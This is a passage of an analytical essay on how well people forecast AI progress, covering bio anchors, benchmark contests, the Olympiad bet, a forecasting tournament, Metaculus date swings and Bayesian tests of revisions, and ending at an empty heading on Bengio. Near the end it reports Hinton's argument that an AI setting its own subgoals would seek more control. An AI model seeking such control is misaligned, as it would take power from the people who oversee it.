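Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom and roughly how much companies would spend on it. Her largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but later measurements put the figure at about 200%, a threefold improvement.

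Alexander relied on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model against data from the research organisation Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Raw computing power alone grew 3.6-fold a year, as much as they had expected from hardware, spending and algorithms together.

Small differences in an annual rate matter a great deal over such distances. Suppose transformative AI needed a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3, which is roughly the gap Alexander has in mind when he speaks of twelve orders of magnitude. The formula then gives these waits, counted from 2020:

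| Assumed growth | Effective compute each year | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson's expectation | 3.6× | 22 years |
| The same, with only the algorithmic rate corrected | 8.3× | 13 years |
| Epoch's measurements | 10.7× | 12 years |

Correcting the algorithmic rate removes nearly all of the error. Cotra had taken it mainly from a 2020 paper on image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 researchers could match a 2012 image classifier with 44 times less computing, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra used a slower rate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on something as broad as transformative AI. Even at 68%, the wait in the table would be about 18 years. Alexander's explanation is that matching an old classifier was an easy task with few gains left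 to find, while many remained at the frontier.

Cotra had warned readers about this number, saying she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". At least one critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, noticed the warning at the time but treated it as a side issue. Her 2022 revision moved her median ten years earlier, but not simply by raising this rate. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, argued in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster and that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such rates instead of ranges. The second criticism has held up well. By Alexander's account, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast from early 2026.

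With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model gives a median arrival date of 2030. Alexander treats this as a partial vindication of the method, because 2030 is close to what forecasters now think. But nobody can score that median until advanced AI arrives, and agreement with current opinion is a much weaker test. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the review, objects that the hard part was always estimating how much computing advanced AI requires, and that Cotra got this badly wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a related objection to the original report, that averaging guesses about something one doesn't understand gives a number with no connection to reality. Alexander's figures can't settle the dispute over how much computing is required, because they only measure how fast developers are progressing.

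### A scenario written in August 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who expected advanced AI much sooner than Cotra did, wrote "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year story of AI that he made as realistic as he could. In the story, companies in 2022 further train their language models to answer questions and hold engaging conversations, and people enjoy the resulting chatbots, although intellectuals find them shallow. In 2023, training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the hype is "insane", and people argue bitterly about whether the models understand anything.

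Little about ChatGPT would have surprised a reader of the essay, which came close on the date, the product, the training method and the public reaction. Some of its wrong predictions put progress too late. It predicted expert-level play at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but in November 2022 Meta announced Cicero, a system that ranked in the top tenth of the human players it met in an online league. The essay also predicted that the age of the AI assistant would begin only in 2026.

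Kokotajlo's story is hard to grade because he put no probabilities on most of its events. Graders have to decide how much credit to give for "insane" hype, for example, and they can disagree. People are also more likely to remember scenarios that came true than ones that didn't. The essay shows that somebody could foresee ChatGPT in some detail from what was public in the summer of 2021, but it doesn't show how much confidence a reader should have had in the forecast at the time.

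### The contest over test scores

Numerical forecasts with deadlines avoid this problem. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid the forecasting company Hypermind to run a contest on four benchmarks. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have reached by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, the collection of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. The other two tested vision. Steinhardt later reviewed the contest in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

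| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the four questions were independent and the intervals well calibrated, two or more such misses would happen about 5% of the time. On MATH, the forecasters expected a score of 52% in 2025, which Steinhardt initially found startlingly high. The actual score came within two points of that three years early. Only the result for robustness against deliberate attack fell short of the forecast, and that test is more relevant to safety than the others.

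The size of the miss was partly luck. The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, and Google released the result on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. Before that, the best score was about 7%. If Google had waited until 1 July, the forecasters would have been scored as too optimistic about mathematics. They should still have given more than a tiny probability to a score of 50%, but the timing is a good reason not to read much into the exact gap between the forecast of 12.7% and the result of 50.3%.

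Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had not tried. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool spread over four years and 60 to 70 people, or about $20 per person per question, and the website limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But he also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to forecast the 2026 MATH score, with no limit on the width of their distribution. The actual score in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that distribution.

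Extending the scaling trend known at the time would also have led forecasters to predict a low score. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" found that scores rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. But the loss on mathematical text might fall smoothly while scores on competition problems stayed near zero and then rose quickly, as GPT-3's addition scores had. Minerva then combined scale with mathematical training data and known techniques, such as having the model write out its reasoning.

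Forecasters did better the next year, still without knowing about ChatGPT. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own distributions for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at his 41st percentile, so he had expected slightly more progress. The MMLU result, 86.4%, was at his 66th. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, cites these percentiles as a second underestimate, but Steinhardt underestimated progress only on MMLU. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, did about as well as he did.

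The Hypermind forecasters did worse on MMLU. In July their median forecast for 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining Minerva's results with Chinchilla's would already give 74.2%, so the forecasters' median for the following summer was below what developers could get from existing models. When the contest closed in August, their whole distribution was still far below the eventual result. Of the cases in these records, this comes closest to a plain failure to account for published information.

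### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, were publicly debating whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. Christiano expected trends to continue. Yudkowsky thought they might continue or break, and that people mostly find the smooth trend in hindsight. They looked for a topic on which their views gave different predictions, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians.

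Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed to forecast whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%. Christiano first said less than 4%, then went up to 8% after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. His earlier median guess was that in five years automated systems would solve about a tenth of the problems on the Olympiad's shortlist, excluding two of the easier kinds. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

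Yudkowsky won, but both had thought the event unlikely, and the result favours his view over Christiano's by only about two to one. On this evidence alone, someone who had thought them equally reliable should now give Yudkowsky's view a probability of 67% and Christiano's 33%. During the exchange, Christiano complained that it was hard to get Yudkowsky to commit to any prediction, and Yudkowsky called their list of disagreements a "pretty bare portfolio".

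Christiano's probability matters more here than who won. He was as committed as anyone to extrapolating smooth trends, but he remarked that one can't extend a trend very far from so early a point. There were few data points on formal mathematics, so his confidence in smooth progress led him to assign a low probability to a large advance within four years. Someone who expects smooth progress can therefore be more surprised when a particular achievement comes early.

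### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest set of forecasts from the months before ChatGPT comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts on AI, biological weapons, nuclear war and other dangers. They worked through 172 questions in four stages, first alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade one another. The organisers rewarded accuracy and good written arguments. The forecasters made their last changes on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

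By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports how much probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
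| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both thought each of these results less likely than not, and the superforecasters gave them less than half the probability the experts did. Minerva's score came out as the tournament was beginning, but in the first stage the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Steinhardt notes that they had missed Minerva, perhaps for lack of time. By the later stage they had heard of his contest, which one of the written arguments calls "a warning to not underestimate future progress", and they raised their forecasts, but not by enough.

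The participants' written arguments also show that they knew about scaling laws. Hadshar lists "scaling laws may hold" among the teams' reasons for expecting advanced AI sooner. The reasons for expecting it later include the possibility that the laws would fail, a shortage of training data, diminishing returns, and the poor record of earlier AI forecasts. These were serious reasons in 2022, and GPT-3's developers had shared some of these concerns. The superforecasters had heard the case for rapid progress but gave it little weight.

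The errors on AI can't be put down to poor forecasting overall or a general habit of underestimating technology. Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic. The median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

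Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change on every question and one that extended the existing trend. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. These results cover all 38 questions, many of them about quantities that change slowly or disasters that didn't occur, so they don't show that extending a trend would have predicted the Olympiad medal.

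### Forecasts of arrival dates in the tournament

The superforecasters' dates were further from Cotra's than her critics' dates were. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The median for the nine AI experts who answered was 2046. To count as advanced AI, a single system had to, among other things, learn a difficult video game in the equivalent of 100 hours of play and pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a person. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' expectations about prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, the chance of affordable transformative AI by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%.

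The answers depended heavily on the wording. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance to artificial general intelligence by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound change. They gave 3.8% to transformative AI by the same year, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. About 26% of them put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at 50% or higher, yet about 38% agreed that such AI would arise within 50 years, which is almost the same period. Some of them must therefore have agreed with the statement while putting the chance by 2070 below 50%. The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so some of them may have answered after trying ChatGPT.

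None of these dates has been tested yet. The superforecasters also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the five AI experts who answered gave 9%. That question will be settled before most of the others.

### From a missed test score to an opinion about danger

The four AI results in the tournament count against the superforecasters, but less strongly than the product of the probabilities they gave, about 1 in 32,000, would imply. Multiplying assumes that the questions are independent, but all four depend heavily on how fast language models improve, so someone who was wrong about that rate would be wrong on all of them. The chance of all four results together was at most 2.3%, the chance of the least likely one, and it could have been near that figure if the questions were closely enough related. Events that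 unlikely do happen, and Steinhardt's contest is hardly a separate confirmation, because it used two of the same tests over an overlapping period.

These records also contain no probability for ChatGPT itself. A mid-2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts comes closer. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the researchers expected AI to need years to write a high-school history essay, or to beat an expert at answering questions that are easy to look up. ChatGPT was writing such essays a few months later. A researcher who sincerely held that view had reason to change her mind a lot when ChatGPT came out, unlike a reader of Kokotajlo's essay.

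The ceiling on updates differed widely among the forecasters. A superforecaster who gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance could coherently multiply some other credence by as much as 43 when it happened, while Yudkowsky, at 16%, could multiply one by about six. But if a person thinks an AI gold medal by 2025 is equally likely whether advanced AI turns out safe or ends in catastrophe, the medal should not directly change her credence in AI doom, however much it surprised her. It might still raise that credence by leading her to expect advanced AI sooner.

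The tournament's organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose views on long-term risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy and beliefs about each of the long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. The scores therefore don't show that the worried participants were better forecasters. However, the measure of accuracy combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so a link between forecasting AI well and fearing it could have gone undetected.

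## The 2022 dispute over forecasts that moved in a foreseeable direction

The benchmark contests and the Olympiad bet ended with results, but nobody can yet score a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, so people have to judge such forecasts by how they move. In spring 2022, some months before ChatGPT, two forecast dates on the forecasting site Metaculus moved a long way in a few weeks. Eliezer Yudkowsky said the direction had been obvious for years. If he was right, the forecasters should already have changed their forecasts.

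### The fall in the Metaculus date

The better known of the two questions, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 18 January 2020. Users predict when a single system will be able to complete a list of tasks that includes passing a Turing test, scoring well on the SAT and playing video games. The published date is the median of their answers. A companion question about "general AI" has harder tasks.

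According to Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), the forecast date for weakly general AI had drifted around the 2040s for about a year and then fell to 2033 in a single week. The fall coincided with news of DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, PaLM, a large language model from Google, and the Chinchilla results. Alexander did not think any of the three was a bigger advance than GPT-3, and he could think of four or five equally exciting developments in the past decade, so he found it hard to justify halving the remaining wait from twenty years to ten. He wondered whether the forecasters were being influenced by one another's mood. Many of them read LessWrong, a discussion site where Yudkowsky had announced at the start of April that he now expected AI to kill nearly everyone. The announcement frightened people, although it contained little new about dates.

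On 12 May DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images and hold a conversation, and the forecast date moved earlier again. The update "2029!!" was added to the title of one blog post, *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), that spring or later.

The median date could have moved much earlier without many people changing their minds. Metaculus gives recent predictions extra weight, so on a question with about 300 forecasters, about 18 new predictions can shift the result substantially. The number of forecasters also rose from 284 to 354 in a month. If the newcomers predicted earlier dates, they would have moved the median earlier even if nobody else had changed their forecast. Conservation of expected evidence applies to one person's credences, so it need not hold for a crowd whose membership changes, because such a crowd has no single set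 of expectations.

### Yudkowsky's charge and the demand for a record

On 18 April Yudkowsky wrote that a slightly better Bayesian spends her life watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" in which she had moved six years earlier. He asked whether a Metaculus prediction of what a forecast would be in three years might be saner than the current forecast. After Gato's release, he wrote that other people had waited for an obvious whack on the head, and added, "I didn't update off this."

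In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), Jotto999 compared this to a financial pundit who always warns of a recession, declines to say when, and takes credit each time the market falls. To earn a reputation as a forecaster, a person has to write forecasts down in advance, word them clearly enough that everyone will agree on the outcome, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had done little of this. He had avoided naming years because he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, and conceded only that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050".

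He deserves some credit for that concession, which he made in December 2021. By May 2022 the forecasters' median for general AI had fallen from 2052 to 2035, moving towards the view he had publicly taken. But "well before 2050" covers both 2025 and 2040, and the forecasters' move doesn't show that he was right, since the event hadn't happened.

The dispute continued in the comments on Jotto999's essay. Zack Davis suggested that "six years" referred to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. On this reading, Yudkowsky accepted in 2016 that deep learning works, and the Metaculus forecasters did so only after seeing the systems of 2022. Yudkowsky called his April remark a successful advance prediction, because asking what the forecast would be in three years implied that the date would move earlier again, and it did within a month. Eli Tyre replied that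 if the date hadn't moved earlier, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would have forgotten the remark.

A commenter called artifex made the sharpest objection. He gave an 80% chance that the forecast date for general AI would fall by five years at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would rise by five years. Both happened, as the date rose from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 in September and later fell to March 2038. Anyone who knows that a forecast fluctuates a lot can predict a large fall at some point without any insight into AI.

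Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky on the substance. Gato combined already published components, so he thought the forecasters should have changed their forecasts before they saw it. He also said that neither he nor Yudkowsky had much of a forecasting record, and that outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over either of them.

### What Gato told one forecaster

David Johnston, who had forecast on the question, moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. The community had been at 2042 when he was at 2034. He said his main doubt had been whether anybody would try to combine language tasks and game playing in one system. If that never became an exciting area of research, AI might master every task on the list years before a single system could do them all. Gato removed most of this doubt.

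Kokotajlo's point about published components doesn't refute this. The components showed that a combined system was possible, but not that a laboratory would choose to build one. Before May 2022, a forecaster could have expected every ability to arrive on schedule and still forecast a late date for the question.

Johnston's explanation also limits how much his eight-year change means. He learned something about what laboratories would choose to build, which mattered because of how the question was worded. It had much less bearing on when AI would transform the economy, and almost none on how dangerous AI would be. His doubt might also explain why the date had moved later during 2021. For someone with that doubt, each month in which nobody tried the combination was a reason to make the date a little later. Once somebody tried it, the date would become much earlier. Johnston spoke only for himself,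 though, and said he also deferred somewhat to the community.

### The dates from 2020 to 2026

Metaculus's median dates have moved in both directions over the life of the two questions.

| When people read the site | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| April 2022 | 2033 | 2045 |
| July 2022 | | 2036 |
| September 2022 | | 2043 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
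| March 2023 | 2025 | about 2033 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The 2045 figure comes from a reply to *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022), and the February 2026 figure comes from the Longterm Wiki's copy of the question. In mid-2026, Metaculus's ranges were September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI and March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

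During the April 2022 fall, one forum post announced that the median date for the first artificial general intelligence had dropped six years, to 2036. A commenter pointed out that it had been 2032 in November 2020. The median had therefore moved four years later over those seventeen months, though the new date looked alarming to anyone who compared it only with the month before. People who complain that the forecasters only ever moved one way are leaving out 2021, when the median moved later. The post spoke of general AI, but a reader described the criteria as four tasks that AI had almost solved, which fits the weakly general question.

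Extrapolating the trend that followed also gave poor predictions. In March 2023 a commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* fitted a straight line to the forecast dates for general AI. The forecast date had been moving earlier by 5.5 years per year, and at that rate it would match the current date on 9 October 2025. When he used only the predictions made since the start of 2022, the rate was 16 years per year and the two dates would match on 31 October 2023. In late October 2025 the forecasters' median was June 2033, about the same as when he fitted the line. The forecast date for weakly general AI had moved back by more than two years.

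As long as advanced AI hasn't arrived, a forecaster's expected date for it should tend to move later. Suppose she gives an event a 5% chance of happening each year until it happens, so her expected wait is always 20 years. There is a 95% chance that a year passes without the event, which moves her expected date one year later. This is balanced by the 5% chance that the event arrives 19 years before she expected it, so on average the date doesn't move. If her expected date for advanced AI stays at 2033 from 2023 to 2026, that suggests she has been receiving enough evidence of faster progress to offset the delay.

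### Testing the revisions

Economists have a standard check for forecasts that move too predictably. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, considered people who repeatedly forecast the same event as it approaches. If a forecaster uses all her information, her latest revision should be uncorrelated with the one before. For example, if she raised her forecast last month and knew that such increases are, on average, followed by further increases, she should have raised it further already.

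Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of them. Forecasters who revised upwards tended to revise upwards again, which suggests that they only partly adjusted to new information each time. The habit Yudkowsky complained about on Metaculus is therefore common among professional forecasters.

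The test is hard to apply to the rough readings for weakly general AI because the result depends on a single revision. In whole years, the successive revisions are +15, −14, −5, −3, +2 and 0. Multiplying each revision by the next and adding the products gives −131, which suggests that forecasters overshoot and then reverse. Without the first revision, the rise from 2020 to 2021, the total is +79, which suggests the slow, one-directional updating that Yudkowsky described. That rise also ends at 2047, the highest date that a commenter could find, and using this peak exaggerates the reversal.

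*Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) addressed this weakness by combining forecasts of many events. *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, a Bank of England study of UK inflation, used seven events with about 23 monthly forecasts each. It could also check whether past revisions predicted the final errors, because the actual inflation figures eventually became available. By contrast, the arrival of general AI is a single event whose date is still unknown.

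Augenblick and Rabin's test applies to credences rather than dates. It compares the squared changes in a credence with the fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), where p is the credence. Uncertainty is therefore largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

Suppose a person gives a 20% probability to general AI arriving by 2035. She goes up to 30% after an impressive model and back to 20% after a disappointing one, and this happens five times. Each of the ten moves contributes 0.1² = 0.01, so the total movement is 0.10. Her uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 at both the start and the end, so it has not fallen, and the movement is not matched by any learning.

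That isn't yet proof of an error, because the two quantities need to be equal only on average. Augenblick and Rabin derive a limit that holds for any pattern of evidence. For someone who starts at 20%, there is at most a 5% chance that the total will exceed about 2.18, which would take 218 moves of this size. The limit on large rises is tighter for this particular pattern. A Bayesian at 20% has at most a 2/3 chance of ever reaching 30%. For her to return to 20%, her credence in the opposite outcome must rise from 70% to 80%, which has at most a 7/8 chance of happening. Each round trip therefore has a probability of at most 7/12, and five in a row have a probability of at most 6.8%. For six, the limit is below 4%. These limits apply only if someone chose 20% and 30% beforehand as the levels to watch.

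The test can miss a steady drift entirely. If a person rises from 20% to 90% in seven steps of ten points, her movement is 7 × 0.01 = 0.07. Her uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.16 to 0.09, so she passes. Nordhaus's test would flag her because all her revisions have the same sign. Even so, a Bayesian at 20% has up to a 22% chance of reaching 90% at some point, so one such climb is only weak evidence that she isn't updating as a Bayesian would.

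### Why a median date can drift without error

Metaculus reports medians, and the conservation rule doesn't apply to medians. Suppose a forecaster thinks advanced AI will arrive in either 2030 or 2080, and gives 45% to the first date and 55% to the second. Her median is 2080. Next month she will receive some news. There is an 80% chance that it will raise the 45% to 55%, and a 20% chance that it will cut it to 5%. Her expected credence in 2030 is

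0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 5% = 45%,

the same as now, so she has nothing to correct. But there is an 80% chance that her median will jump from 2080 to 2030, and no chance that it will move later. She can foresee, correctly, that her median will probably fall by fifty years. She still shouldn't move it today, because she still thinks 2080 the likelier date.

Her mean date satisfies the rule. It is 2057.5 now, with an 80% chance of moving five years earlier and a 20% chance of moving twenty years later, so the expected change is zero.

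So Yudkowsky's suggestion of forecasting the forecast wouldn't have settled whether his charge was right, because a sensible forecaster's guess at her median in three years can differ from her median today. She would have to forecast a probability instead, such as her probability that general AI arrives by 2036. If she expected that probability to be higher on average in three years than it is today, she would be violating conservation of expected evidence.

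The changes in 2022 also look less dramatic when dates are converted into probabilities. On 20 April, the Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving before 2032, 50% before 2045 and 75% before 2067. If they spread the probability between 2032 and 2045 evenly, they gave it about a 33% chance of arriving by 2036. By July their median had moved nine years earlier, to 2036, which raised that chance to 50%. Evidence that they had considered about 65% likely could have justified the increase.

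A single series of dates can't prove that a forecaster is irrational. Augenblick and Rabin show this even for expected values, which do obey the conservation rule. For any series of expected values, some pattern of evidence would make that series almost certain. For example, a forecaster's expected date might have a 99% chance of moving one year earlier at each revision and a 1% chance of moving 99 years later. The average change is zero, but she has a 90% chance of moving the date earlier ten times in a row. An observer who sees only those ten revisions can't know that she was allowing for a rare jump in the other direction.

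A series of credences can prove somewhat more, because credences can't go below 0% or above 100%. A Bayesian would consider it very unlikely that her own credence would rise from 1% to 50% or make dozens of large swings. A moderate rise would not be so unlikely, and a long drift in one direction can happen without a reasoning error. To establish Yudkowsky's charge, someone would need the probabilities that the same forecasters gave to fixed deadlines, on many questions, over several years. The medians people quoted in 2022 come from a changing group of forecasters and concern two questions that overlap heavily.

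### The later quarrel over Open Philanthropy's dates

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 20 December 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, this time naming Open Philanthropy, where Ajeya Cotra wrote her forecast. He believed that before ChatGPT the organization had been badly mistaken in holding a median of 30 years to advanced AI and a low probability of ruin, and that these views had controlled its funding. He invited people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong.

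Holden Karnofsky, one of the organisation's leaders, had already answered part of this in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* in December 2021. He argued that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerned assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly didn't make. But he also called her method the biggest influence on his own AI timelines, apart from trust in other people, so Yudkowsky had grounds for treating it as central.

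One person with some inside knowledge accepted the summary, roughly a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin, but disputed its effects. He said funders of technical research mostly act as if AI will come soon anyway, because they can best influence those cases. He also credited Open Philanthropy with spending heavily on the chance of advanced AI within two decades when most people thought it was much further off. An engineer who had worked on Tom Davidson's model, which gave earlier dates than Cotra's, said the basic version existed by December 2021 and a nearly final report was ready well before ChatGPT. That counts against the idea that the organisation reconsidered only when the public did.

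In the discussion, Yudkowsky described his 2021 position as mostly a claim that neither he nor Cotra knew the date. He also held that her premises were false and that, if people insisted he name the direction of her predictable error, her dates were too late. Cotra revised her forecast the following August in the direction he had named, though mostly for reasons other than new results. Another participant objected that Yudkowsky had implied dates of his own, around 2028 to 2030, through a bet and a remark that children might not live to see kindergarten. That participant thought Cotra's explicit forecast would look better than Yudkowsky's implicit one if AI capable of destroying humanity arrived after 2037.

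Much of this dispute depends on reading a median as a prediction. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives Cotra's best guess as an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, well before her median of 2050. One defender compared the median to life expectancy. A 52-year-old American woman in 1990 could expect to live about 30 more years, but that was not a prediction that she would die in 2020. Yudkowsky had rejected this defence in advance. He compared people who conceded a 10% chance by 2036 to an expert on a sinking ship who tells the passengers there is a 10% chance of it going down within a week. His complaint is fair about what listeners take away, because people plan around the median date and forget the chance that transformative AI arrives earlier.

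The difference in scores is modest. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, someone who gave that a 50% chance will have done better than Cotra's report by a factor of 2.8, and someone who was certain of it by a factor of 5.6. If it doesn't, the person who was certain will be wrong, and the report will have done better than the person at 50% by a factor of about 1.6.

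## Who grew alarmed after ChatGPT, and how much of it could have been foreseen

The forecasters who moved their dates in spring 2022 were a few hundred people who followed AI closely. Many more people became alarmed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Whether their alarm violated conservation of expected evidence depends on what the two systems added to earlier ones and on what they had believed beforehand.

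### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 added

GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs in 2020, but it continued whatever text it received, so users had to phrase a request as the beginning of a document. OpenAI largely fixed this in January 2022 with InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to users' requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second network to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce answers that the second would score highly. Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

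ChatGPT applied the same method to conversations, starting from a newer model that had finished training early in 2022. It could refer back to earlier parts of a conversation and correct itself when a user objected. Developers could already get almost everything else it did from the models OpenAI was selling. The larger change was that anyone could try ChatGPT free in a browser without learning how to write prompts, and a million people signed up within five days.

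For someone who had used InstructGPT, ChatGPT was weak evidence about what AI could do. Most people had not used InstructGPT, so they first learned from ChatGPT what language models had been able to do for most of a year.

Public attention is evidence about how much money and competition will follow, and it also makes a worry easier to voice. In March 2023, Chris Leong suggested in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that the forecasts might be the "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence, a signal that lets people act on a danger without looking foolish. Greg Colbourn replied that the alarm had first gone off at DeepMind in 2017, or perhaps at OpenAI in 2020. Such a signal can change what people say and do while adding little to their evidence.

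People who had been following AI closely reacted less. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), found that neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 had much effect on Metaculus's forecast date for weakly general AI. That slightly understates the change, since the forecast date became three years earlier between October 2022 and March 2023. But it had shifted more in one week of April 2022.

GPT-4 was a bigger step in ability. OpenAI gave it a range of exams and compared it with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

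| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated US bar exam | about 10th percentile | about 90th percentile |
| Law school admission test | 40th percentile | 88th percentile |
| Advanced Placement calculus, out of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Advanced Placement English literature, out of 5 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-4's 90th percentile ranking on the bar exam is probably too high, because the comparison group included many people who were retaking the exam after failing. OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, the measure that scaling laws cover, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. But the loss did not indicate that the calculus score would rise from 1 to 4 while the literature score stayed the same.

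### Hinton and the joke

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had thought that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. By May 2023 he was saying it might be 20 years away, or five. He also said in an interview with Lazarus (2023), *The godfather of AI*, that he had always more or less ignored the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, but now saw a significant chance of it.

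One of Hinton's reasons for alarm was that PaLM could explain why a joke is funny. He had told people for years that AI would not be able to do this for a long time, but then PaLM explained a joke he had made up. Since he had named the test in advance and expected AI to fail it, he was justified in updating a lot when it passed. Nobody could have predicted this result from a loss curve in 2020. But Google had advertised PaLM's ability to explain jokes in April 2022, while Hinton worked there and about a year before he went public.

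His other main reason was a comparison between brains and computers. He told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed brains were better. He now thought digital networks might be a superior form of intelligence, because thousands of identical copies can each learn something and share it with all the others at once. Sara Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he also observed that these models know far more than any person with far fewer connections. Much of this evidence was available by 2020. Copies of a neural network could always share what they learned, and GPT-3 had about 570 times fewer parameters than the 100 trillion connections Hinton attributes to the brain.

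He also argued that an AI able to set its own subgoals would seek more control, since control helps with almost any goal. This is an old argument that he had come to take seriously.

When Lazarus pressed him for a probability of catastrophe, he said, admittedly "in a very sloppy way", that someone with two alternatives and very little understanding should say 50%. He could have used the same reasoning to say 50% in 1980, so we can't calculate how far his credence moved.

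### Bengio's two revisions

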